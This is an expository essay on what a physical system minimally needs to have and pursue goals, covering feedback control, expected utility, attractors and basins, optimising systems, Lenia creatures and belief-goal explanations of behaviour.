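# What a physical system minimally needs in order to represent, choose and pursue goals

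## What it would take for a physical system to have a goal

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to steer itself, or the world around it, towards a particular outcome. Biologists attribute it to salmon returning to the streams where they hatched, engineers to torpedoes homing in on ships, and economists to people choosing between options. The modern debate took shape in the 1940s with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Arturo Rosenblueth and colleagues argued in 1943 that negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's course, governs all goal-directed behaviour. Philosophers have tried ever since to state necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness. Lee and McShea reviewed those attempts in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020) and found no consensus.

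Most people would say that a person deciding how to get to campus has a goal and that a ball rolling down the side of a bowl does not, but they disagree about a thermostat. The ball rolls down when released and comes to rest at the bottom. The thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. The person wonders whether to walk or take the bus, looks at the weather forecast, and picks one.

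It is hard to say what the ball lacks. Philosophers have named two marks of goal-directed behaviour: persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to reach the goal from many starting points. The ball has both. Mathematicians call the bottom of the bowl an attractor, a set of states that a system approaches from a wider set of starting states and then does not leave. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the ball because it has no separate parts that respond to one another, as a torpedo's sensors and rudder do. He also added a requirement meant to exclude anything that follows from simple physical law, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement "somewhat obscure". By contrast, *The ground of optimization*, an essay on optimisation in physical systems, counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though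 one that no microscopic change could redirect to another resting place.

Opinion on the thermostat is just as divided. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy credited it with beliefs, and in *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described it as turning off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. Two recent theories of agency reject the thermostat for different reasons. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), it falls short of the minimum for an agent because it only compares the current temperature with a set point and doesn't appraise what matters. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that a designer chose the target, whereas a living thing's most basic goal, to stay viable, comes from its own organisation. A thermostat that could appraise what matters might therefore satisfy the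 first theory but still fail the second.

### The sense-act loop

The state of a system is a full description of it at one moment, and its dynamics are the rule that gives its next state. For a ball rolling in a bowl, the state is the ball's position and velocity, and gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl determine the dynamics. The state and dynamics are enough to predict where the ball ends up.

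We can further divide the thermostat example into the device and the room. At each step the device receives an observation (a temperature reading) and produces an action (heating on or off). The room's next temperature depends on its present temperature, that action, and chance events such as someone opening a window. The sensor then reads the new temperature, and the cycle repeats. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) writes h for the history, everything the system has observed and done so far, and π(a | h) for the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action a after history h. With a set point of 20°C, the thermostat's policy uses only the latest reading, switching the heating on if it is below 20°C and off otherwise. The person's policy draws on a longer history, which might include last week's late buses as well as this morning's forecast.

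Anything with inputs and outputs has a policy in this sense, so having one cannot be what separates the person from the ball. Even the ball has a policy if we treat the slope beneath it as the observation and the direction it rolls as the action. We also have to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. Similarly, we could draw the thermostat's boundary around the unit on the wall, or around the unit and the boiler together.

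### Expected utility and the walk to campus

What the person does between observing and acting is easier to pin down with some decision theory. The bus example comes from Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, who ask what an agent needs physically. In their account the person first builds a world-model, an internal representation of the surroundings that includes the person's own place in them. The person then makes a copy of it for each available action, and in each copy imagines taking that action. Each possible outcome gets a probability p and a utility U, a number that is higher for outcomes the person prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

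E = Σ p × U

Suppose the person puts the chance of rain at 0.8, and cares only about staying dry and getting exercise. Getting wet counts −10 and exercise counts +5. Walking in the rain therefore comes to −10 + 5 = −5, and walking in dry weather to +5. The expected utility of walking is

(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −4 + 1 = −3

Adlam and colleagues don't give a score for the bus, saying only that the person should take it if it scores higher than walking. On the stated assumptions, the bus scores 0 because it keeps the person dry but provides no exercise, so it beats walking, which scores −3. More generally, if the chance of rain is p, walking scores 5 − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 0.5. If a new forecast lowered p to 0.3, walking would score +2 and the person would walk.

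Adlam and colleagues claim only that the formula captures the approximate form of many decisions, not that commuters actually do this arithmetic. They call it an unrealistic idealization and accept that real people sometimes fail to take the best option or value outcomes in odd ways.

### Two lists of minimal conditions

From this picture Adlam and colleagues extract three conditions, each of which they take to be necessary for agency. An agent must be able to construct a world-model. It must be able to use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions. And it must be able to reliably perform the action that maximizes expected utility. The last condition asks for an ability, so a person who now and then gets on the wrong bus still meets it. (The talk of copying matters because quantum physics forbids copying an unknown state, which is how they reach the conclusion in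 their title.)

A thermostat fails the first requirement because it has no world-model. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that artificial intelligence textbooks define agents more broadly. In the classification they discuss, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig place thermostats at the lowest level, as "simple reflex agents", which act on fixed condition-action rules. At the next level is a robot vacuum that keeps track of where it has been, followed by a robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that reaches the destination by a set time, and then a taxi that also trades off time, cost and comfort. Adlam and colleagues have something like the last of these in mind. They want to capture the kind of agency that people exercise when they deliberate, and do not say it is the only proper notion of agency.

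That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it may require more than the minimum. The taxi that only needs to arrive on time already seems to have a goal, even though it makes no trade-offs. The formula can represent this goal by giving punctual arrival a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0, so that the best action is the one most likely to get the taxi there on time. A system can therefore have a goal without the finely graded values of the bus example.

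A second list comes from engineering. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, define what they call functional agency, also by three conditions:

- Action generation: the system can generate actions, based on information from its environment, in the direction of some objective.
- Outcome model: it can represent relationships between actions and outcomes.
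- Adaptation: when the outcome model changes, it can change its behaviour so as to maintain or improve its performance.

Miehling and colleagues grade systems on each of these three capacities. The thermostat gets the lowest grade for action generation, "reactive", and "none" for the other two. Its designer knew that heating warms a room, but nothing in the device represents that fact. Humans get the top grade on all three because they act on flexible knowledge and beliefs, imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and revise how they learn. Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as a spectrum but exclude the thermostat from it because it cannot adapt.

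Levine illustrates the exclusion with a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools below the set point, the thermostat's signal for heat turns on the air conditioner. The room gets colder, so the signal stays on, whereas a person who noticed the swap would reverse the switch.

Both lists require something inside the system that connects actions with their outcomes and guides what the system does. Only the second list names adaptation as a separate condition, but the first already covers most of it. An agent that works out its choice afresh from its world-model will choose differently when the model changes, as the person does when the forecast drops from 0.8 to 0.3. The lists differ more over how good the choice must be. Adlam and colleagues require the best available action, while Miehling and colleagues require only one that serves the objective.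 Miehling and colleagues also accept a simpler model, counting mere correlations between actions and outcomes as a low grade of outcome model.

Both lists describe what a system needs in order to pursue a goal once it has one, without specifying what a goal consists of. Adlam and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed set of values or desires. Miehling and colleagues limit their definition to autonomy over means and leave aside whether the system generates its own ends.

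### Behaviour, inner structure and attribution

Much of the disagreement about thermostats comes from treating three questions as one: what behaviour counts as goal-directed, what inner structure produces that behaviour, and what an observer is entitled to say about a system. Someone can answer one of these without answering the others.

Lee and McShea concentrate on behaviour. They measure persistence by how much more often than chance a system moves towards its goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by how much longer its path is than that of a system heading straight there. The measures apply to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient, to people following a heat source and, in principle, to the temperature of a house controlled by a thermostat. Lee and McShea set no score above which a system has a goal, and it is hard to see how they could, because the ball would score so well. Okasha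 points out that humans pursue a goal fleetingly, switch to another, or give up, so a test of persistence would sometimes rank people, the clearest case of creatures with goals, below the ball.

Okasha looks inside the system for what makes its behaviour goal-directed. A system can produce such behaviour by holding an inner state that represents the goal, comparing it with the actual state, and changing the actual state in response. Okasha considers this the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes, but doubts that it covers every case biologists care about, such as a tadpole growing into a frog. This requires much less than a world-model used for deliberation. Read literally, it seems to include a thermostat, whose set point stands for a temperature and whose switch acts on the difference, though one may doubt whether a dial position represents anything.

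Learning how a system works inside can also correct an impression given by its behaviour. *Portia* spiders take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments described by Okasha show that the spiders follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they look as if they had planned the route. An accurate description of the detours alone would not have revealed this rule.

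Whether a system has a goal is a separate question from whether an observer can justifiably say it does, because a fact can hold even if no one can detect it. Nagel rejected the view that an internal program makes a process goal-directed, because observers cannot see the program. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell. McCarthy was interested in when an observer may ascribe beliefs to a machine. He held that an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, understand or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is therefore legitimate but not very useful, since we already know how it works.

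Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an observer's arbitrary choice of reference point. They say that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the "goal" of setting it to 20°, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. They also cite a classic result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, because every action is then equally good. These examples show that some standard is needed, but not that all standards are equally good. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible basis for choosing one.

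Even with a sensible standard, watching a system may not be enough to tell whether it has a goal, or which one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested a text-generating AI system on finding its way across a grid, notes that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Success is also ambiguous, because different beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Suppose a person deciding whether to walk to campus values getting wet at −10 and not walking at 0. If they think the chance of rain is 0.3 and value exercise at +5, walking is worth +2. If they think the chance is 0.8 and value exercise at +9, walking is worth +1, so they walk in both cases. An observer who could vary the forecast, and who knew that the person believed it, could tell these values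 apart, because someone who values exercise at +5 stops walking when the chance of rain passes 0.5, and someone who values it at +9 stops when it passes 0.9. An observer who knew the utilities instead could use the switching point to work out how far the person trusted the forecast. If the observer knows neither, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world-model with a goal, and without further assumptions no amount of watching will tell them apart.

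## Goals described as attractors

One way to explain goals is to look only at where a system's states lead, leaving aside what it may represent or want. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces this approach to an anti-aircraft predictor that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War. It had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a target.

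In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow study an object purely through its inputs and outputs. They call its behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy for its output. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because it runs in an orderly way without moving towards any final condition.

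In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admit that this is vague, and look for something more exact in negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. They are not quite consistent about whether all purposeful behaviour needs such feedback. They write that it may be considered to require it, but they also describe a kind that lacks it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct. They firmly equate only "teleological" behaviour with negative feedback, so the snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological. They also grade feedback by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a source wherever it is, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

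The simplest case of error correction fits in one line. Let x be the present state, x* the goal, and k the fraction of the gap that the system corrects at each step. The next state is

x′ = x* + (1 − k)(x − x*)

Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the system and the goal by 1 − k. If k = 0.5 and the system starts 10 units away, the gap runs 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, never reaching zero but getting as close to it as we like. If k = 1.5, the system overshoots, but the gap still shrinks, running 10, −5, 2.5. If k = 2.5, the gap runs 10, −15, 22.5, and each correction widens it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this failure in patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. A system that receives signals from the goal therefore approaches it only if its corrections also shrink the gap,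 which in this equation means that k lies between 0 and 2.

### Attractors and basins

This requirement has a general form in the theory of dynamical systems. A set of states A is an attractor if a system that starts in A stays there, systems that start in some larger set around A get ever closer to A, and no smaller part of A has both of these properties. If f is the rule that takes each state to the next, then fⁿ(x) is the state that a system starting at x reaches after n steps. The basin of attraction of A is the set of starting states x for which the distance between fⁿ(x) and A shrinks to zero as n grows. In the equation above with k = 0.5, the attractor is the single state x* and its basin is the whole line. With k = 2.5, a system that starts at x* still stays there, but x* is no longer an attractor because no system that starts elsewhere approaches it.

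*Attractors*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, compares attractors to lakes and basins to the land that drains into them. Rain that falls well inside a basin drains into its lake, but near the watershed a slight gust determines which lake the rain reaches. An attractor can also be a closed loop of states, called a limit cycle. For example, the pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into the same regular swing from many starting positions. A satellite's orbit also repeats, but it is not an attractor, because a satellite that is nudged stays in its new orbit instead of returning to the old one.

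### Goals far from equilibrium

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes that a goal is an attractor that lies far from equilibrium. This resolves the old puzzle of how a future goal can direct a system without acting backwards in time. Each state determines the next, and the system seems to be pulled toward the end state only because every path in the basin of attraction leads there.

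The traditional signs of goal-directedness then follow from the definitions. Equifinality means that different starting points lead to the same end, which is what it means for them to share a basin. Persistence follows because the next state depends only on the present one, so a system that has been knocked off course behaves like one that started where the knock left it. Suppose that k = 0.5, the gap is down to 2.5, and something pushes the system 6 units further away. The gap becomes 8.5, then 4.25, then 2.125, as it would in a run that began at 8.5. Plasticity follows because systems that start in different places reach the attractor by different routes. Heylighen says that attractors also explain negative feedback and concerted action, in which many parts contribute to one result. These properties hold only within the basin, and a push out of it may send the system to another attractor.

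The goal may also move. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile chasing a plane. The missile's position never settles, but its distance from the plane shrinks, so the attractor appears when we describe the missile's position relative to the plane.

The words "far from equilibrium" exclude cases like a ball at rest at the bottom of a pit, which *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) contrasts with a goal. The ball stays there without any energy input, whereas reaching and maintaining a goal state takes a continuing supply of energy. A house at 20°C in winter meets this condition because it would cool to the outdoor temperature if the heating stopped.

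Busseniers and colleagues use networks of chemical reactions to ask how goals could arise without a designer. In one of their examples, substance a turns into b, b turns into c, and c turns back into b. Nothing makes a, so it runs out, and the network ends up with only b and c, each constantly used up and remade. We can treat the survival of b as a goal, the reaction that consumes it as a perturbation, and the reaction that produces it as an action. The example shows how a stable pattern can outlast its original ingredients, but it doesn't show that the pattern is far from equilibrium. Two substances at ordinary chemical equilibrium also turn into each other, and they could keep doing so in a sealed jar with no energy coming in. Whether a self-maintaining network needs an energy supply depends on the physics of its reactions, which this part of the formalism leaves out.

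### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) reaches nearly the same idea from computer science. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, and that keeps doing so despite perturbations. The clause about perturbations adds little, since a perturbation that leaves the system in the basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. The requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin matters more, because it excludes systems that merely stay where they are. A capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because the cap only keeps the water in place, and a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return.

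Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It stores an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program continues from the new value and can still reach 1.414. Only some starting values lead there, although Flint gives the basin as every number the computer can store. With Flint's step size of 0.001, each step multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2). An estimate of 1 rises gradually to 1.414. An estimate of −1 goes to −1.414, the other square root, and an estimate of 0 never moves. An estimate of 30 diverges, becoming about −78 after one step and about 1,800 after two.

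Flint grades optimising systems on three properties. Robustness is how many aspects of the system one can disturb, and how severely, before it stops moving toward its target. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly, but a growing tree does not. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot move the vase somewhere else, whereas making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

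These distinctions matter because we can learn very little about what kind of system we are looking at from convergence alone. Suppose a ball is rolling in a bowl of syrup so thick that it never overshoots the bottom. If the bowl is suitably curved, the ball's distance from the bottom shrinks by a fixed fraction in each unit of time. With a fraction of a half, a ball released 10 cm from the bottom will be 5 cm away after one unit and 2.5 cm away after two. An idealised proportional heater, whose output is proportional to the gap between the room's temperature and the set point, can produce the same pattern in a room that loses no heat. A room that starts 10 degrees too cold could be 5 degrees too cold after one step and 2.5 after two. The equation x′ = x* + (1 − k)(x − x*), with k = 0.5, describes both systems, and nobody could tell from the distances which one had produced them.

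A steady disturbance doesn't distinguish the heater from the ball either. If the room loses 1 degree per step, its temperature settles 2 degrees below the set point, where the heater's correction of half the gap offsets the loss. A current in the syrup that carries the ball 1 cm per step holds it 2 cm from the bottom for the same reason.

We can tell the two apart only by interfering with something other than x. Cutting the power sets the heater's k to 0 but does not affect the ball. Turning a dial changes the heater's x*, whereas changing the ball's x* requires moving or reshaping the bowl. The first intervention tests for the energy supply that Heylighen requires, and the second tests for Flint's retargetability.

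### Whether energy marks the difference

Heylighen excludes the ball because its return to the bottom of the bowl does not display "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) quote this remark in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* and dispute the energy condition he builds on it. The condition may exclude some systems that have goals and include some that do not.

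Counting every attractor that depends on a continuing supply of energy as a goal includes too much. The swing of a spring-driven clock is an attractor that lasts only while the spring supplies energy, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that clocks are purposeful. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues that making a marble in a bowl or a damped pendulum more complicated does not turn it into a system with goals. One of his elaborate pendulums hangs in a chamber without gravity, where an electromagnet powered by an outside generator pulls on its steel bob. Without current, the magnet would stop drawing the bob back to its resting place, but it is hard to see how supplying that current could give the pendulum a goal.

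Cool and colleagues argue that the condition also excludes too much. Their evidence comes from Lenia, a simulated grid of cells, each holding a value between 0 and 1. At each step, a fixed growth rule raises or lowers each cell's value according to a weighted average of the values around it. From certain starting patterns, the rule produces compact shapes, known as creatures, that glide across the grid while keeping their form, although nothing in the rule corresponds to energy.

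The experiment tested what creatures do near regions from which they receive no information. Cool and colleagues marked parts of the grid as occluded, left those cells out of every average, and rescaled what remained. They placed four kinds of creature in ten different layouts, started each one from the centre in 360 directions, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. They first measured how much each creature's shape varies when undisturbed, and counted a creature as recovered once its shape, averaged over five frames, was back within that range.

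Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from occluded regions. The most successful, the Orbium, rotated left when it detected an occlusion on its front right side, and turned more strongly as it got nearer. Another kind sometimes collapsed into an oscillating shape and then moved off in the opposite direction, and a third skirted the edges. The fourth died on contact. Cool and colleagues call the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, though the name implies more than they found. Leaving empty cells out of an average raises the average, so an occluded region alters growth at the creature's edge, much as a physical obstacle might.

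They then placed a permanent occlusion, three cells by three, at each point on each creature's body. An occlusion on either flank made the creature turn away from that side. The points that produced the largest turns lay next to points where the creature died or permanently lost its form, and large turns occurred only when the shape was badly distorted and slow to recover. Cool and colleagues explain this by the form of the attractor, which contains the same shape at every position and heading. A creature pushed close to the edge of its basin recovers its shape but may end up facing another way. They call this partial equifinality because recovery always restores the shape but not always the heading. The creature that died had a fatal zone along its front, which left it no room to turn.

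Cool and colleagues say that Lenia creatures satisfy many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, yet the energy condition excludes them however rich their behaviour is. They prefer to place every system, from the ball in the bowl upwards, on one scale according to the structure of its attractors. This counts against Heylighen only if we already believe that the creatures have goals, and Cool and colleagues say only that they "perhaps" do. Heylighen could reply that a simulation of goal-directedness need not itself be goal-directed. Cool and colleagues also accept that nothing about basins in general makes a creature turn away from danger rather than towards it; these particular creatures happen to turn away. Still, the study shows that a system can recover from disturbances, and even avoid them, under a rule that doesn't include energy. If energy matters to having a goal, it must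 be for some reason other than producing these behaviours.

Describing a goal as an attractor also does not explain how the system works inside. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* examines neural cellular automata, grids of cells that learn to grow a pattern and repair it. Learning to hold a shape could create a basin of attraction around it, so treating repair as a return to an attractor may explain why these systems survive some damage even when their training included none. But it does not show how the system organises the repair, or which parts do what.

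### Where the observer draws the boundary

The accounts so far assume that many starting states can funnel into a few. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, points out that the basic laws of physics do not allow this. The laws are reversible, so the exact state of every particle fixes the past as well as the future. Two different starting states of the whole universe therefore cannot lead to the same final state, because nothing in that final state could determine which of them had happened. When a ball comes to rest in a bowl, we see a funnel because we follow the ball and ignore the molecules in the bowl and the air, whose motions preserve some trace of where the ball started.

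Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who controls a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. If there are three molecules, each of which may start on either side, the gas has 2³ = 8 possible starting arrangements but only one final arrangement, with all three on the left. Taken by itself, the gas behaves as if it had the goal of shrinking. But the demon has to observe the molecules to know when to open the door, and it records what it sees. Its memory starts blank and ends in one of eight states, a different one for each starting arrangement. If we treat the gas and the memory as one system, it has eight possible states at both the start and the end, so it no longer converges on a single state.

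This is a problem for *The ground of optimization*, which proposes studying closed systems that include whatever is doing the optimising. Flint denies that the universe as a whole is an optimising system, except perhaps an extremely weak one, because nearly all its possible states are already disordered and the target set is hardly smaller than the basin. The same reasoning applies to a ball and a valley sealed in a box. Far more microscopic states have the ball at the bottom, with its energy spread around as heat, than have it halfway up the side. Reversible laws cannot map a larger number of states into a smaller one, so the target set cannot be smaller than the set of states that lead into it. It is small only if we count the ball's positions and ignore how the molecules are arranged.

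The choice of what to count also affects Flint's other verdicts. Flint says that billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Cutting a branch off a young tree also changes its final shape, but Flint still counts the tree as an optimising system because any fully grown shape belongs to the target set. By that standard, being at rest is a target for the billiard balls too. *Defining optimization*, a research group's problem statement, lists finding a formal definition of optimization among the group's core research problems.

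Samengo draws a much stronger conclusion, that purposeful agents do not exist in themselves and are mental constructs of observers. The argument about boundaries doesn't support this. Once we choose a boundary and a set of variables, whether different starting states converge is a matter of fact, and observers can be wrong about it. Some boundaries are also better than others because, according to Samengo, observers ascribe goals in order to predict things with little effort. If the demon sometimes stopped working, anyone who thought that the gas wanted to shrink would make bad predictions during those periods.

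Samengo's definition of a goal is too broad. It lets an observer ascribe a goal to any part of the world whose entropy falls, entropy being a measure of how many microscopic arrangements the part might be in. A cup of hot coffee would qualify, because it loses entropy as it cools and ends at room temperature however hot it starts. Samengo accepts that even a trivial local decrease is enough, but adds that observers do not bother to ascribe goals when the source of the order is obvious.

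### Flames and hurricanes

Despite these difficulties, the attractor account explains apparent purpose by ordinary causes. It also replaces the vague question of whether a system has a goal with questions we can answer by measurement, such as how large a push the system can recover from and how quickly it recovers. The account makes sense of intermediate cases too. Flint imagines adding a robot to the valley to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it, which makes the system more robust by a definite amount.

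Some things that few people would credit with goals also score well on the same measurements. A candle flame leans over in a draught and straightens up when the draught stops. It is far from equilibrium because it constantly consumes wax and oxygen, and a hard enough puff pushes it out of its basin and extinguishes it. A hurricane draws energy from a warm sea and recovers its form after disturbances that would wreck a machine. Both seem to meet Heylighen's definition. Bedau makes a similar point about the vortex in a draining bath, which lasts only as long as water keeps flowing into it. He argues that water is good for a plant but not for the vortex it sustains, because a vortex has no interests.

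Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree doesn't clearly place flames and hurricanes low on the scale. Ranking systems by robustness alone could put a hurricane above a thermostat, because the hurricane withstands far more. A thermostat stops working if someone cuts a single wire, and Flint notes that putting a robot in the valley adds new ways for the system to break. Ranking by retargetability would reverse that order, since only the thermostat has a dial for changing its target, but it would also lower the tree's ranking.

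Other writers keep part of the attractor account and add conditions to it. Bedau requires that the behaviour benefit something. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors that serve an organism's self-maintenance. That may not exclude flames, which also maintain themselves in a way. Mossio and Bich (2014) say it is controversial whether systems that organise themselves by using up energy are self-determining in even a simple sense. None of these additions lets the account cover a person who spends years looking for a lost city that never existed, because the search has no state of success to converge on.

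## What a description by goals and beliefs adds

Animals, like people, can aim at something that never comes. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, who criticised feedback accounts of purpose in 1959 and in a 1963 book, described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. If the goal of a behaviour is the state it leads to, this crouching has no goal, because no catch follows. If we drop the requirement that the cat succeeds, too many goals fit. Tugby (2024) argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that the crouch is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse.

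Saying that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared does not solve the problem, because this test can assign the wrong goals. Scheffler replied that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so the test gives it a second goal that it did not have. The test can also miss a goal that the cat did have. Tugby imagines an owner who would offer the cat some salmon at the very moment a mouse came out. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. Adding "unless something gets in the way" does not help much, because nobody can list everything that might get in the way. If an obstacle is simply whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, then the claim that it would catch the mouse unless something stopped it is true of any object, even a doorstop.

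Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of some systems, and that it makes such "would have" statements true, just as a glass's fragility makes it true that the glass would break if dropped. That may be right, but it doesn't explain what the cat has that the doorstop lacks.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the 1943 paper on feedback by Rosenblueth and colleagues. He pointed out that its definition of behaviour covers a perfectly static object with other things moving around it, so a lamp post would count as behaving when traffic passes. He also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, asking what difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man if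 mechanical sensors and controls steered it instead of a driver. They also noted, as Tugby reports, that a weapon can home in on innocent people against its designer's intentions. That is a fair answer to Taylor, since the goal we infer from the weapon's behaviour is plainly not the designer's.

Taylor himself proposed explaining purpose by desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. This easily explains the cat's behavior, since the cat wants a mouse and believes there is one behind the hole. But the proposal assumes the notions that the feedback theorists were trying to explain.

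### Predicting the middle from the end

In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) try to derive something like belief from physics without assuming it. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who understands physical processes perfectly well but has no concept of a mind, and ask whether she would ever have reason to invent that concept.

They introduce her through the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use to study how children understand other people's beliefs. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a different box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. Young children tend to point to the box where the marble is now. The ultra-scientist cannot answer, because "look for" means nothing to her. If the experimenter asks instead which box Sally's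 path will bring her closer to, she answers that she does not know Sally's internal mechanism and has not seen enough to predict the path.

Suppose the scientist now watches an experiment with an unfamiliar blob, 1 cm across. A ball rolls down a rugged slope and, within 5 seconds, drops out of one of two chutes 10 cm apart. In more than 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the chute the ball comes out of by the time it drops. The blob never exceeds a certain speed. The scientist knows where the blob starts and finishes, but has no record of its path. She wants to predict which side of a line midway between the chutes it will be on after 3 seconds.

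The argument's first premise is that the scientist's expectations about what happens later can help her predict what happens earlier. Suppose that the blob's top speed is 2 cm per second and that the ball is going to fall from the left-hand chute, 5 cm from the line. After 3 seconds the blob has at most 2 seconds left, so it can't be more than 4 cm from its destination and must already be on the left. After 1 second it could still be on either side. McGregor and Chrisley use the term "temporal interpolation" for filling in the middle of a process from its beginning, its expected end and limits on what can happen in between.

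The regularities do not have to be perfect. McGregor and Chrisley suppose that half of all releases send the ball left with 99% reliability, the other half send it right just as reliably, and the blob ends up under the ball's chute 90% of the time. In 100 trials, 50 of them with leftward releases, the blob misses the ball 10 times, and they allow for one more trial in which the ball goes the wrong way. Even if all 11 of these trials had leftward releases, the blob would still travel left in 39 of the 50, or 78%.

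As with attractors, the future does not act on the past here, because the scientist infers the end from earlier trials. Tugby adds in *Teleology* that explaining something by an outcome does not require the outcome to happen, since a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything.

She could in principle predict the blob's movement from the ball's release instead, because the release determines which chute the ball comes out of. But the slope is so rugged that a list of every release that sends the blob left would look like an arbitrary set of numbers, whereas "the blob ends up under the ball" is short. If a leftward release always sent the ball to the left-hand chute, she could predict the blob's movement from the release just as easily and would have no reason to mention where the blob ends up.

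So far, her description of the blob includes something like a goal but no beliefs. For all she knows, the ball attracts the blob as a magnet would. Anyone who reasoned this way about Sally would conclude that, because she usually ends up holding her marble, she must be heading for the box that contains it. They would fail the test, as the young children did.

### Where belief comes in

The second premise is that physical influence is local. An event elsewhere can affect the blob only if it changes what reaches the blob's surface. McGregor and Chrisley therefore put the slope in a lead-lined box, hang the box by cables in a vacuum, and have its door close once the ball is rolling. After that, very little could pass from the ball to the blob.

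In a new trial, the ball starts on a course for chute 1. The door closes, and the scientist switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts the ball to chute 2. She should still predict that the blob will head for chute 1, because the field has changed nothing inside the blob or at its surface, so the blob must move exactly as it would have without the field. If she instead reasoned back from where the ball will fall, relying on the fact that blobs nearly always end up under the ball, she would wrongly predict chute 2.

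To get this right, she has to imagine a situation in which nobody had switched on the field. McGregor and Chrisley conclude that this imagined situation serves as a belief and the ball's arrival overhead serves as a goal. The blob does what would achieve the goal if the belief were true. The same reasoning gives the right answer in the Sally–Anne test, because moving the marble has no effect on Sally until she opens a box.

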